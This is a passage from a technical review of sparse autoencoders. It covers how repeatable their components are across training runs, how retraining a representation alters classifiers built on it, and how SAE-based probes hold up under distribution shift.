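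On Pythia, the whole improvement comes from allowing negative activations, and the penalty reverses part of it. On DINOv2, the penalty helps the codes. No version improves both stability and reconstruction. iSAE is more stable than TopK but reconstructs slightly less well, and iSAE-ME does the opposite. Negative activations also make a component harder to name, because the name has to cover what both signs mean.

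Choi and colleagues' tests support the claim that iSAE is more stable than TopK. In the largest CLIP dictionaries, iSAE's directions agreed at 0.68 and its codes at 0.59, compared with 0.56 and 0.50 for TopK.

Better codes helped ConSDL on Pythia and DINOv2, but iSAE-ME's more powerful encoder lowered agreement on the same two models. This may be because iSAE-ME learns its encoder along with the dictionary, so two runs can learn different encoders, while ConSDL has no encoder weights to learn. That explanation would fit Nelson and colleagues' suspicion that optimization is the remaining obstacle, but nobody has compared the two methods with everything else held equal.

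### Fewer interchangeable solutions

The ordered SAE of Wang and colleagues gives the components, whose order is otherwise arbitrary, a fixed order by also scoring reconstructions that use only the first ℓ components:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{\ell} p_\ell\,\big\|h-D_{1:\ell}\,z_{1:\ell}\big\|^2.$$

Here p_ℓ is the weight given to length ℓ. Component 1 contributes to every term and component 2 to all but one, so putting the most useful components first lowers the loss. Matryoshka SAEs similarly order a few large groups of components, but they don't fix the order within each group.

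Depending on the weights, this loss can favour a broad mixture over the true components. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far in stating a theorem that, if the data determine the dictionary, the best solution is the true dictionary in order of frequency, whatever the weights. Suppose each input has one active component of strength 1, A on 60% of inputs and B on 40%, and the two directions are 60 degrees apart. If component 1 is A and component 2 is B, reconstruction from component 1 alone misses every B input and has an average error of 0.4, while the full reconstruction has no error. With 90% of the weight on the first length, the loss is 0.36. A single component between A and B, used for every input, has a lower loss because its average error is about 0.24 at both lengths.

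On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 components, ordered SAEs had a more consistent order than Matryoshka SAEs, but their directions agreed less overall. Their early components agreed more than those of the Matryoshka SAEs, but this advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 components. A stable order is of limited use because matching already accounts for reordering and many components have no good counterpart at any position.

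Standard training also does not determine how a component's detector relates to its direction. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) defines a component's alignment score as the dot product of its encoder row w (the detector) and its decoder column d (the direction). If a component reconstructs an input αd perfectly on its own, with no biases, its detector must return α, so w · αd = α and the score w · d is 1. In trained SAEs, many components have scores near 1, but a second group has scores near zero. A component's score correlates at 0.65 with how well it matches a component in another dictionary.

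Aligned training fixes every score at 1. It learns a free vector a for each component and calculates the detector as

$$w=a+\frac{1-a\cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d.$$

If d is (1, 0) and a is (0.3, 0.5), the detector becomes (1, 0.5). The part perpendicular to d stays free, so the detector can still avoid responding to other components. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 components, aligned SAEs agreed more across seeds than ordinary ones throughout training. They also reconstructed better at most sparsity levels and had almost no components that were never active. Having fewer inactive components may explain some of the gain in agreement, because inactive components rarely match. The method adds no setting to tune and almost no computation, so it is a good first choice, although the evidence covers only two model families.

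A weight penalty is a cruder way to narrow the range of solutions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* added the sum of the squared encoder and decoder weights to the loss. Since every decoder direction had length 1, the penalty effectively acted only on the encoder. On the small language model Pythia-70M, the share of live components whose encoder and decoder directions both matched across training runs rose from under 2% to about 35%.

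But the number of live components fell from 16,384 to about 1,700 in the setting with 40 active components per token. So although the share of components that returned rose from 2% to 35%, their number rose only from about 328 to about 595. The 2% baseline was also unusually low, since Paulo and Belrose found 42% on a somewhat larger model with a similarly strict test. The study attributes much of the gain to the smaller dictionary, but it did not include an ordinary SAE with 1,700 components for comparison. The surviving components were also harder to describe. Only 185 of 300 sampled components received a valid description, compared with all 300 without the penalty.

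Gerasimov and colleagues changed the loss to give more weight to errors in directions in which the activations vary little. Ordinary squared error depends mostly on directions in which they vary a lot, so it does little to determine the components that matter only in other directions. The change could reduce the share of unstable components on GPT-2, but the SAE then explained substantially less of the variance.

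### Combining several runs

A team can also accept that runs differ and select the components that many runs share. Gerasimov and colleagues went through the components of several SAEs one by one, adding each to a pool only if its cosine similarity with every component already in the pool was below 0.7. They estimated how often each pooled component appeared across the runs, used the 16,384 most common ones as the starting dictionary of a new SAE, and then trained that SAE for only about 2 million tokens.

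Even with four source SAEs, this procedure selected mostly components that reappear often. After the brief training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. A dictionary made from the least common components did worse than an SAE that started from random directions and trained for just as long. Descriptions of the components in the most common group predicted activations slightly better than descriptions of an ordinary SAE's components, scoring 0.850 against 0.818. On two tests of whether removing components changes only the intended concept, the pooled dictionary did slightly worse, scoring 0.258 against 0.269 on one and 0.090 against 0.107 on the other.

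The final training partly undid the selection, because some components moved towards directions that reappear less often. Gerasimov and colleagues think this suggests that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction. Selecting what is common can also discard a rare regularity that only a few runs found, as with the prototype runs of topic models. But pooling selects each component separately, so it can combine the common parts of many runs.

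The pool requires several SAEs and does not make a single training run more repeatable. But training several SAEs need not take longer than using ConSDL. Choi and colleagues found that one ConSDL run with a large dictionary takes about as long as ten TopK runs, which would be enough for a reasonable pool. The pooled SAE also keeps its fast encoder, which helps when a classifier has to process many inputs. But its codes still come from a single pass, and Gerasimov and colleagues measured only the stability of its directions.

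### Starting from the same dictionary

In 2025, Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, which tie every component to typical data points. K-means clustering first finds a set of cluster centres c_j in the activations. Each component must then stay close to a weighted average of them:

$$d_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j+r_i,\qquad w_{ij}\ge0,\quad \sum_j w_{ij}=1,\quad \|r_i\|\le\delta.$$

The last term lets a component move away from the average by at most δ. Fel and colleagues reported that these SAEs were more stable than ordinary ones and attributed this to the restriction.

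Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, give a different explanation. In the standard implementation, each component starts exactly at one cluster centre and all runs use the same centres, so their dictionaries are identical before training begins. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison start from different random directions. To separate the effect of the restriction from that of the starting point, Brzozowski and Chung also trained ordinary TopK SAEs that started from the cluster centres. The distance in this table is 1 minus the average cosine of matched components, so a lower distance means more stable components. R² is the explained variance.

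| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: R² | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, start at cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAE with the fixed start was the most stable on both models and reconstructed better than the archetypal one. In another test on Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal SAEs different random starts. The distance between runs, now measured from each component to its nearest neighbour, fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary SAEs, it fell to 0.17. In these experiments, the archetypal restriction made it harder for separate runs to converge.

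Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with the measurement. Activations often share a constant part, which makes all cluster centres point in similar directions. On Pythia, the average cosine similarity between different centres was 0.36, and subtracting the mean reduced it to 0.002. Fel and colleagues' paper describes a standardization step that would remove this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung did not find that step in the public code.

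This is strong evidence that the original comparison could not show what it was meant to show, but weaker evidence that the restriction never helps. The image experiment used only pictures of rabbits, the text experiment used one layer of one model, and Brzozowski and Chung did not search for better settings. In one of their two experiments on Pythia, archetypal runs from a shared start hardly drifted apart. In the other, which used different text and a different training length, they drifted apart by 0.17. But two other groups also had trouble with the method. Choi and colleagues could not train it stably, and Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction on text.

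A shared starting point probably also explains why a set of SAEs for PaliGemma 2, a Google model that adds image input to Gemma 2 2B, is unusually stable. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) studied which components change when a language model learns to use images. They trained the language model's public Gemma Scope SAEs further on PaliGemma's activations, then compared each component with the one that had the same number in the original SAE.

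Training was repeated for eight layers with a new seed and data order to check that the result did not depend on the run. Components with the same number had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 between the two runs, and 84% reached at least 0.9. Only about 72 of the 16,384 components in each layer were most similar to a component with a different number in the other run.

Matching component numbers suggest a shared starting point, as in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, since chance would produce only about one match per layer. Batra and colleagues changed only the seed and the data order, so both runs presumably began from the same Gemma Scope dictionary, and the components kept their numbers because they never moved far from it. A control on LLaVA-MORE, another image-and-language model, supports this. SAEs trained there from random weights learned directions unrelated to those with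 the same numbers in the language model's SAE.

Still, only part of the agreement comes from the shared starting point. A quarter of the PaliGemma components turned more than 28 degrees from their starting direction, to a cosine below 0.881. If two runs turned such a component in unrelated directions, the results would have a cosine of at most about 0.881², or 0.78. But only 16% of components had a cosine below 0.9 between the runs. If the eight retrained layers are typical, at least 9% of components turned more than 28 degrees and still had a cosine of 0.9 or higher between the runs, so the data must have moved them in much the same way both times.

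Someone who has to update a classifier can keep most components recognizable, using little compute, by continuing training from the old dictionary. This doesn't test whether the data determine the components, because a mistake in the old dictionary can survive in every later version. Starting from cluster centres is a less dependable way to keep components recognizable, since new data can move the centres.

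### Does more agreement mean more accurate components?

SAEs can agree perfectly across runs without learning anything if they always start from the same dictionary and never change it. A 2024 method by Marks and colleagues trains several SAEs in parallel and rewards them for learning similar components. Their agreement is partly a result of this reward, so a fair test would compare SAEs from separately trained groups.

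ConSDL's agreement does reflect accuracy when the true directions are known. Choi and colleagues generated activations from sets of 3,072 to 12,288 random directions, whose frequencies ranged from equal to very unequal. ConSDL recovered the directions and codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings, whereas the SAEs did much worse with large dictionaries and unequal frequencies. The strong correlation between agreement and recovery mentioned at the start comes from these experiments.

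As in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests, computing better codes after training helped only when the dictionary was already good. With 3,072 true directions, a ReLU SAE learned a good dictionary, and recomputing the codes separately for each input raised their correlation with the true codes from 0.83 to 0.98. With about 9,000 true directions, a TopK SAE learned a poor dictionary, and recomputing the codes left the correlation at 0.05. But in all these settings the true components were active independently of one another, whereas real concepts often occur together.

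Agreement between runs can also understate an improvement, as it did for the ordered SAE. Wang and colleagues tested it on artificial data generated from 100 directions in 80 dimensions. Switching from an ordinary TopK SAE to the ordered one raised agreement between runs only from 0.57 to 0.66, but raised agreement with the true directions from 0.48 to 0.81. If two runs have independent errors, the cosine between them should be roughly the product of their cosines with the true directions. For the ordered SAE, that product is 0.81², or 0.66, which matches the measured value. For the ordinary SAE, it is 0.48², or 0.23, far below the measured 0.57, so its runs must have shared many of their errors.

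This calculation is rough, since it uses averages over all components. The improvement may also come more from training than from order, because the ordered SAE's reconstruction error was less than a third of the ordinary SAE's. In a second set of artificial experiments, based on those of Song and colleagues, the ordered SAE reconstructed less well than other SAEs and was only about as consistent.

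## Does retraining the representation change the classifier built on it?

Retraining changes some components, even with the most repeatable training methods. If a classifier keeps its old weights, it applies them to the wrong components and its decisions are no longer meaningful. Refitting the weights usually restores accuracy, but individual decisions and the components they depend on can still change.

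### Old weights on a new code

In the restaurant example, a classifier that flags reviews with more than two remarks about food has a weight of 1 on the food component and 0 on the service component. A review with one remark about food and three about service scores 1, so the classifier doesn't flag it. After the axes turn by 45 degrees, the same review has the code (2.83, 1.41), and the old weights give it a score of 2.83, so the classifier flags it.

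Recommender systems have this problem on a large scale. They often represent each user and each item, such as a film, by a list of numbers, or vector, and score a pair by the dot product of their vectors. In *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization*, Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025) compared versions of a Netflix recommender trained two weeks apart. The average cosine similarity between a user's old and new vectors was 0.013. Combining new user vectors with old item vectors gave rankings almost unrelated to the original ones, with a rank-biased overlap of 0.035.

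Refitting everything that depends on these vectors can be impractical. Zielnicki and Hsiao describe an application that samples 10 million users a day and trains on the past three months, or about 900 million user vectors. Retraining the recommender daily would mean recomputing all 900 million vectors each time.

To fix this, they standardize the axes of each new version and then rotate its item vectors as close as possible to the old ones. They apply the same rotation to the user vectors, which leaves every dot product within the new version unchanged. This method raised the similarity of user vectors to 0.82 and the rank-biased overlap to 0.62. For versions four weeks apart, the figures were 0.75 and 0.53. Some of the remaining difference may come from real changes in what people watched, which the comparison doesn't separate from differences between training runs.

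Rotation is unsuitable for an SAE's code because it would mix the components. Each old classifier weight can instead be moved to the matching new component, but a weight cannot be transferred if its component has no match.

### When refitting restores the same predictions

Suppose that retraining turns every code x into x′ = Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. A linear classifier with weights w gives the score wᵀx. On the new code, the weights w′ = A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A, give

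$$w'^{\top}x'=w^{\top}A^{-1}A\,x=w^{\top}x.$$

A linear classifier can therefore produce the same sets of scores from the new code as from the old one. If the training objective measures only how well the scores fit the labels, and only one set of scores fits best, refitting the classifier will produce the same scores again.

For the rotated restaurant axes, the weights (1, 0) become (0.71, −0.71). The predictions stay the same, but the explanation changes, since an auditor who used to see one component for food now sees two that each combine food and service. Removing the second component used to have no effect, but now it makes the classifier respond equally to food and service.

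In practice, training usually also penalizes large weights. The squared penalty on the new weights is

$$\|w'\|^2=w^{\top}(A^{\top}A)^{-1}w,$$

which equals the old penalty for all weights only if A is a rotation or a reflection. If retraining instead doubles the scale of one component, half the weight gives the same score, at a quarter of the penalty. Training will then tend to rely more on that component.

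A penalty on the absolute values of the weights changes even under a rotation. In the restaurant example, it rises from 1 to 1.41 because the same rule now uses two weights. This change in the penalty can also change the predictions. Suppose the counts of food and service remarks, measured from their averages, are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the classifier should predict the food count plus half the service count. If the loss is half the mean squared error plus 0.5 times the sum of absolute weights, training makes each weight 0.5 smaller than it would be without the penalty, and sets it to zero if it would have been smaller than 0.5.

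On the old axes, the weights (1, 0.5) become (0.5, 0), so the classifier uses only food. On the turned axes, (1.06, −0.35) becomes (0.56, 0), so the classifier weights food and service equally. A review that is two remarks above average on food and average on service scores 1 with the old classifier and 0.79 with the new one. A review that is one remark above average on food and two above on service scores 0.5 with the old classifier and 1.19 with the new one. The two classifiers rank these reviews in opposite orders, although the data, labels and penalty are the same.

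The next table shows whether refitting is guaranteed to give the same predictions, provided that the training objective has a single best solution.

| Change in the code | No penalty | Squared penalty | Absolute-value penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components reordered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Axes rotated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other invertible linear change | Yes | No | No |
| Information lost or added | No | No | No |

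The "no penalty" column seldom applies to a classifier trained on a full SAE code. With 16,384 components and 2,000 labelled examples, many different sets of weights can fit the labels equally well but may disagree on new inputs. Developers therefore add a penalty or select a few components first. Selecting components also depends on the axes, because retraining may spread information that was in one component over several.

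### Why the argument is only approximate for SAEs

An invertible matrix generally can't map one SAE's codes to another's, because each code has far more entries than the activations have dimensions, and each encoder sets most of those entries to zero by its own rule. But both SAEs reconstruct the same activations, so a weaker version of the argument holds for some classifiers.

Let D and D′ be the two dictionaries, z and z′ the codes they give to one input, and ĥ and ĥ′ the reconstructions. Suppose the old weights have the form w = Dᵀv, where v is a direction in the space of activations. Apart from a constant, the score is then vᵀĥ, which measures how far the reconstruction extends along v. The weights w′ = D′ᵀv do the same with the new code, and

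$$|w^{\top}z-w'^{\top}z'|=|v^{\top}(\hat h-\hat h')|\le\|v\|\,\|\hat h-\hat h'\|.$$

If both SAEs reconstruct well, the two scores must be close. However, this guarantee covers only a small part of the possible classifiers. For GPT-2, weights of this form make up a 768-dimensional subspace of a 16,384-dimensional space. Classifiers with these weights could also have worked directly on the activations, without an SAE.

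A classifier that uses a single component usually falls outside this group. Its score stays at zero until the component's detector passes a threshold, then rises. If no component in the new dictionary has a similar detector, a weighted sum of other components may approximate this behaviour, but this isn't guaranteed.

When token codes are combined into one code per document, retraining can also change the information available to the classifier, even if it only rotates the token codes. The detector of AI-written text by Dugan and colleagues keeps each component's highest activation in the document. Suppose one document has a single token with the code (1, 1) and another has two tokens with the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both documents get the maxima (1, 1), so the classifier has to treat them alike. If retraining rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the maxima become (1.41, 0) for the first document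 and (0.71, 0.71) for the second, and a new classifier can separate them.

### Equal accuracy can hide changed decisions

Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on up to 20%. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and b is the share of inputs that both get wrong, then

$$\text{disagreement}=e_1+e_2-2b.$$

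If the classifiers built before and after retraining the representation each have a 10% error rate, the share of inputs that only one of them misclassifies is 0 if they make the same errors, 18% if their errors are independent, and 20% if they have no errors in common. Both classifiers are 90% accurate in all three cases, so comparing their accuracies cannot show which case holds.

Many decisions can change even when the old and new scores are highly correlated. Suppose the scores jointly follow a normal distribution with correlation r, and both thresholds are at the average. The share of changed decisions is then arccos(r)/π, which is 14% when r is 0.9 and still 4.5% when r is 0.99. Most of the changes affect inputs near the threshold.

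Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use the term predictive multiplicity when classifiers with nearly the same accuracy give conflicting predictions for some inputs. They compare a baseline classifier with its competitors, which are all classifiers of the same type whose error rate is at most ε higher. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change by switching from the baseline to a single competitor. Ambiguity is the share of inputs for which at least one competitor disagrees with the baseline. They prove that discrepancy is at most ε plus twice the baseline's error rate.

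A small example in their paper reaches this limit. Four linear classifiers each get 75 of its 100 points right, which is the best possible, and any two of them disagree on 50 points. On every point, at least one of the four disagrees with the others, so the ambiguity is 100%.

The effect was smaller on real data but still large. Marx and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the records of 5,380 US defendants to predict whether each would be arrested again. The best classifier had an error rate of 32.7%. Switching to one at most one percentage point worse could change 17% of the predictions, and 44% of the defendants could get a different prediction from at least one such classifier. This second share, called ambiguity, ranged from 4% to 53% across eight data sets on arrests and court appearances.

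These figures are worst cases, because Marx and colleagues searched for the competitors that differed most. Retraining yields one new classifier, not necessarily an extreme one. When they instead fitted 1,100 ordinary classifiers with different penalties, the discrepancy was 7% and the ambiguity 10%. These figures are probably a better guide to ordinary refitting, but all these classifiers had the same inputs. Retraining the representation also changes the inputs, so more decisions could change.

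Two classifiers can have different weights even when almost all their predictions agree. One competing classifier had the same error rate as the baseline and nearly identical predictions, but its weight for being 25 or younger was 10.3 instead of 0.5, which would give an auditor a very different impression of how much youth counts. The weights can therefore change even if the representation stays fixed, so a changed weight after retraining is not by itself evidence that a component of the representation changed.

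Two classifiers can also give the same yes-or-no answers but different scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which two such classifiers assign one person risks of 9.3% and 40.0%. Neither flags this person at a threshold of 50%, but if someone later lowers the threshold to 25%, only the second does.

### Changed predictions after an embedding update

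The most direct measurements of how updating a representation changes later decisions come from older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, Megan Leszczynski and colleagues trained embeddings on two copies of Wikipedia collected about a year apart, each with around 4.5 billion tokens. They then trained one classifier on each embedding and counted the held-out examples that the two classifiers labeled differently.

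Leszczynski and colleagues tested linear classifiers on four data sets of short texts, mostly to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and a small neural network that recognized names of people, places and organizations. The classifiers in each pair used the same labelled data and corresponding seeds. The researchers first rotated the two embeddings into alignment because early tests suggested this reduced disagreement. An exact refit of a linear classifier would not need this step, but when a classifier is trained in small steps from random starting weights, the result can depend on the embedding's axes.

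On one sentiment task, adding 1% more text to the embedding's training data changed 15% of the classifier's predictions. The added text may have been irrelevant to those predictions, because a small change in the data can by itself lead the training algorithm to a different solution.

Larger embeddings were more stable. Leszczynski and colleagues varied the number of dimensions from 25 to 800 and the precision, the number of bits used to store each entry, from 1 to 32. Up to about 1,000 bits per word, the percentage of changed predictions roughly followed

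$$C-1.3\log_2 M,$$

where M is the number of bits per word and C depends on the task. For example, storing 100 dimensions at four bits each instead of one doubles the memory twice, which lowers the disagreement by about 2.6 percentage points. In these experiments, the disagreement ranged from 3.6% to 25.9%, so one doubling removed between 5% and 37% of it. Beyond 1,000 bits per word it levelled off, and more than four bits of precision made little difference.

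To explain this, they derived a measure that compares two embeddings without training any classifiers. Let X be a matrix with one row per word and one column per dimension, and let y be a list of numbers to predict, one for each word. The predictions of an unpenalized linear regression are

$$X(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y=Py,$$

where P projects onto the space spanned by the columns of X. If P̃ is the corresponding projection for the second embedding, the eigenspace instability is

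$$\frac{\mathbb E\|Py-\tilde Py\|^2}{\mathbb E\|y\|^2}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\big[(P-\tilde P)^2\,\Sigma\big]}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}.$$

The entries of y are random with mean zero, Σ is their covariance matrix, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The measure is the expected squared difference between the two sets of predictions, relative to the size of y. It is 0 if the columns of both embeddings span the same space. Any invertible linear change preserves that space, so this agrees with the invariance result above. For two words with one-dimensional embeddings and uncorrelated labels of equal variance, the measure is the squared sine of the angle between the two columns, which is 0.25 for an angle of 30 degrees.

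The formula also suggests why more dimensions help. As the columns span more of the available space, the spans of two embeddings can differ less. If each embedding had as many independent columns as there are words, both would span the whole space and the measure would be 0. But that would guarantee agreement only on the words used to fit the regression.

The measure requires a choice of Σ. Leszczynski and colleagues gave more variance to the strongest directions of their largest embeddings, and used validation data to tune how much more. Across embedding sizes, the measure's rank correlations with the observed disagreement were 0.68 to 0.84. Nearest-neighbour overlap lacks the same theoretical justification but did about as well or slightly better, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. Anyone who already computes neighbour overlap therefore gains little by adding this measure.

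The relation between size and stability also appeared, with more noise, in small versions of BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each context. No comparable rule is available for SAEs. A larger SAE dictionary also takes more memory, but often a smaller share of its components reappears after retraining.

*Pretrained Embeddings for E-commerce Machine Learning* (2023) also reports problems with refitted classifiers. Logistic regression on item2vec product embeddings performed poorly, and its results varied widely. A classifier that matched the inner products used in item2vec's own training was more accurate and more stable. A rotation of the embeddings cannot explain this by itself, because properly refitted logistic regression can compensate for it. Either the embeddings also differed in other ways, or the fitting did not reach its best solution.

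### Sparse probes on retrained SAEs

For SAEs, the available evidence mainly concerns the overall quality of sparse probes. Choi and colleagues tested probe quality with three seeds per method. For every class or task, they ranked components by how differently each one activates on positive and negative training examples. The simplest probe uses the top component's activation as its score, and a larger one fits a logistic regression to the top five.

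The next table shows their results for the largest CLIP dictionaries alongside the agreement between runs. The probe scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, averaged over six image data sets. They are close to 1 when images of the right class rank above nearly all others. The number after ± is the standard deviation across seeds.

| Method | Agreement of directions | Agreement of codes | One component | Five components |
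|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.46 ± 0.01 | 0.53 ± 0.00 |
| MP-SAE | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.49 ± 0.01 | 0.57 ± 0.00 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 ± 0.01 | 0.55 ± 0.00 |

The probe scores hardly vary between seeds, even when the components do. MP-SAE has the least repeatable codes in the table, yet its five-component probes are the best and their average score shows no visible variation. This is probably because several components carry information about the same class. Each run selects its components again, so when one doesn't reappear, another that works about as well can replace it.

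On language models, scores averaged over 113 yes-or-no text tasks look equally steady, with standard deviations of 0.00 in every case at this dictionary size. However, averaging over tasks hides much of the variation between seeds. If the score on each task varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.05/√113, or about 0.005, which is barely visible at two decimal places. For one-component iSAE probes on DINOv2, the standard deviation was 0.06 on texture images but 0.02 on the average of all six data sets.

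Delisle and Tan (2026) give a second comparison in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, where a change to training made some components much more repeatable. They rated each component's importance by how much worse the base model predicts text when it is removed from the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important components had no counterpart in another run. Among 50 components chosen at random from the five most affected models, only 19 to 27 would lack one. This qualifies Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that removing unstable components does little damage.

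Delisle and Tan trace the problem to a few enormous activation values, which often occur on the first token of a text. Because of these values, a single axis can hold up to 99.9% of the variance in the activations. A TopK SAE can represent this axis with one aligned component, or with several that point partly along it and cancel out in other directions. Different runs find different groups of these components. Removing one disturbs the cancellation, which explains why they look so important.

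Their remedy is to remove this axis from the activations before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important components that returned from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, ranking importance without the components that point partly along the axis worked almost as well. Anyone who chooses a classifier's components by the usual ranking of importance to the base model may therefore favour the ones least likely to return.

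Delisle and Tan then trained probes on both kinds of SAE to classify film review sentiment, product review sentiment, news topics and emotions. They used five SAEs of each kind per model and the 20 components most informative about the label. The change in SAE training altered accuracy, averaged over tasks and seeds, by less than one percentage point on every model. On individual tasks, the difference ranged from −2.4 to +3.1 points. With 100 components, the average differences were between −0.4 and +0.9 points.

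Unstable components may still matter to probes. The probes selected components by their information about the label, and the components involved in the cancellation make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so the probes may seldom have used them. Delisle and Tan also report accuracy only as an average over the five seeds. Their error bars come from resampling the test examples, so they don't show how much accuracy varies from seed to seed.

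Neither study measures how often probes from different seeds disagree on individual inputs, or whether they use matching components. On film reviews, the 20-component probes on ordinary GPT-2 SAEs averaged 80.8% accuracy. Two probes with that accuracy could agree on every review or disagree on up to 38% of them. Even if they agreed on every review, they could rely on different components, so an audit of the first probe would not apply to the second.

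*The Effects of Randomness on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2020), which studies representations of the points in a network, offers a way to measure the disagreement. It first trains several classifiers on the same embedding to measure how much their own randomness makes them differ. It then trains classifiers on several retrained embeddings and attributes the additional differences to the embeddings. A logistic regression with a squared penalty has a single best solution for given codes, so almost all the disagreement between such probes would come from the SAEs.

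The study also reports the stable core, the share of inputs that get the same class in every run. This share depends heavily on the number of runs. If each run in a yes-or-no task independently departs from the usual answer on 5% of inputs, any two runs disagree on 9.5% of inputs. The stable core is then about 86% for three runs but only about 60% for ten.

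## Do classifiers built on unsupervised components survive distribution shift?

Classifiers built on SAE components have usually done worse on unfamiliar inputs than ordinary probes trained on the base model's raw activations. The SAE classifiers have done better in some tests with other languages and other kinds of images, but part of that advantage came from weak baselines.

### Why components might generalize better

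A probe on raw activations can use anything that separates the classes in its training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind encountered this problem in 2025 when they built a detector of harmful requests. In an early version of their data, only the harmless requests included questions, so a probe could do well by detecting question marks and would then miss harmful questions. They expected a classifier limited to a few SAE components to avoid such shortcuts, because a component for harmful intent should work in any setting.

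A classifier built on unsupervised components fails under distribution shift if its component is tied to the training domain, for example because it responds only to English, or if the concept is spread over several components and the training data reveal only some of them. A component can also represent a shortcut. Smith and colleagues discovered the problem with questions because one of their best-performing components seemed to detect question marks.

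After cleaning the data, they trained classifiers on 4,046 requests, some with added jailbreaks (text meant to make a model comply with a harmful request). They tested on 3,850 requests from other sources, with other jailbreaks. The probe on raw activations had an AUC of 0.999 on these new requests. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Classifiers using a single component did not fit even the training data well. Those using about 20 components were almost perfect on requests like those in training, but clearly worse on the new ones.

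The choice of components is only part of the explanation. Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, which involves no selection of components. Its AUC was 0.002 lower than that of the probe on raw activations for familiar requests, and 0.048 lower for new ones. The reconstruction had evidently lost information that mattered more for new requests than for familiar ones, which fits the earlier finding that unfamiliar inputs use directions the dictionary captures less well. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap between SAE classifiers and the ordinary probe.

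### Finding a component that transfers

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered. They used a chat version of Gemma 2 and public SAEs with about 131,000 components. They selected components on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them, and tested them on four other data sets:

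- IDK, with similar questions about short passages
- BoolQ, with yes-or-no questions
- equations in which a variable may be undefined
- questions about the age of a celebrity or an invented person

On SQuAD, the best components at layer 31 were around 0.8 accurate, compared with 0.9 for a probe on raw activations. Results on the other data sets were uneven. Several components and the probe did well on equations. A few components matched the probe on IDK, but the components did badly on BoolQ. On the celebrity questions, some components did well but the probe failed.

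Heindrich and colleagues selected components separately on each data set and found one with above 80% accuracy every time. At layer 20, however, the components that worked well for BoolQ, equations and celebrities were not the ones they had found with SQuAD. They conclude that the usual selection method misses components that would generalize. But a component selected on one data set may not represent answerability at all. For example, one that detects famous names would do well on the celebrity questions and be useless for equations.

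The selected components had little similarity to one another, as one would expect if each captured a different part of the task. Combining up to five of them raised accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single component. In contrast, rewording the prompt in five ways hardly affected the components or the probe. Robustness to new wording is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work on a new kind of question.

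### Results on 113 tasks

A single concept might be unrepresentative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of classifier on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognizing front-page headlines to judging grammar. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE classifiers were sparse probes like those of Choi and colleagues, with up to 128 components.

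To measure the practical benefit of SAE classifiers, they used validation data to choose among five ordinary methods on raw activations, then repeated the selection with SAE classifiers added. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE classifier for 14 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE classifiers also gave no average gain with as few as two training examples, or when one class was much rarer than the other.

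SAE classifiers also failed to beat logistic regression on average when up to half the training labels were wrong. A collection of sentences labelled for grammar was an exception. Three language models voted on 1,000 of its labels, and the vote differed from 25% of them. On the sentences with disputed labels, a single component that responds to ungrammatical text matched the vote more often than a probe on raw activations did. This gives some support to the original hope, since an SAE trained without labels cannot learn the errors in them. But over all the sentences, the two classifiers were about equally accurate.

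To test distribution shift, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on eight tasks and tested them on 300 altered examples per task. Some examples were in another language, some had altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and some were harder versions of language tests. Logistic regression on raw activations did better overall than the SAE classifier.

A component can fail when the language of the text changes. The best component for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the component was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate that its activity varied by language.

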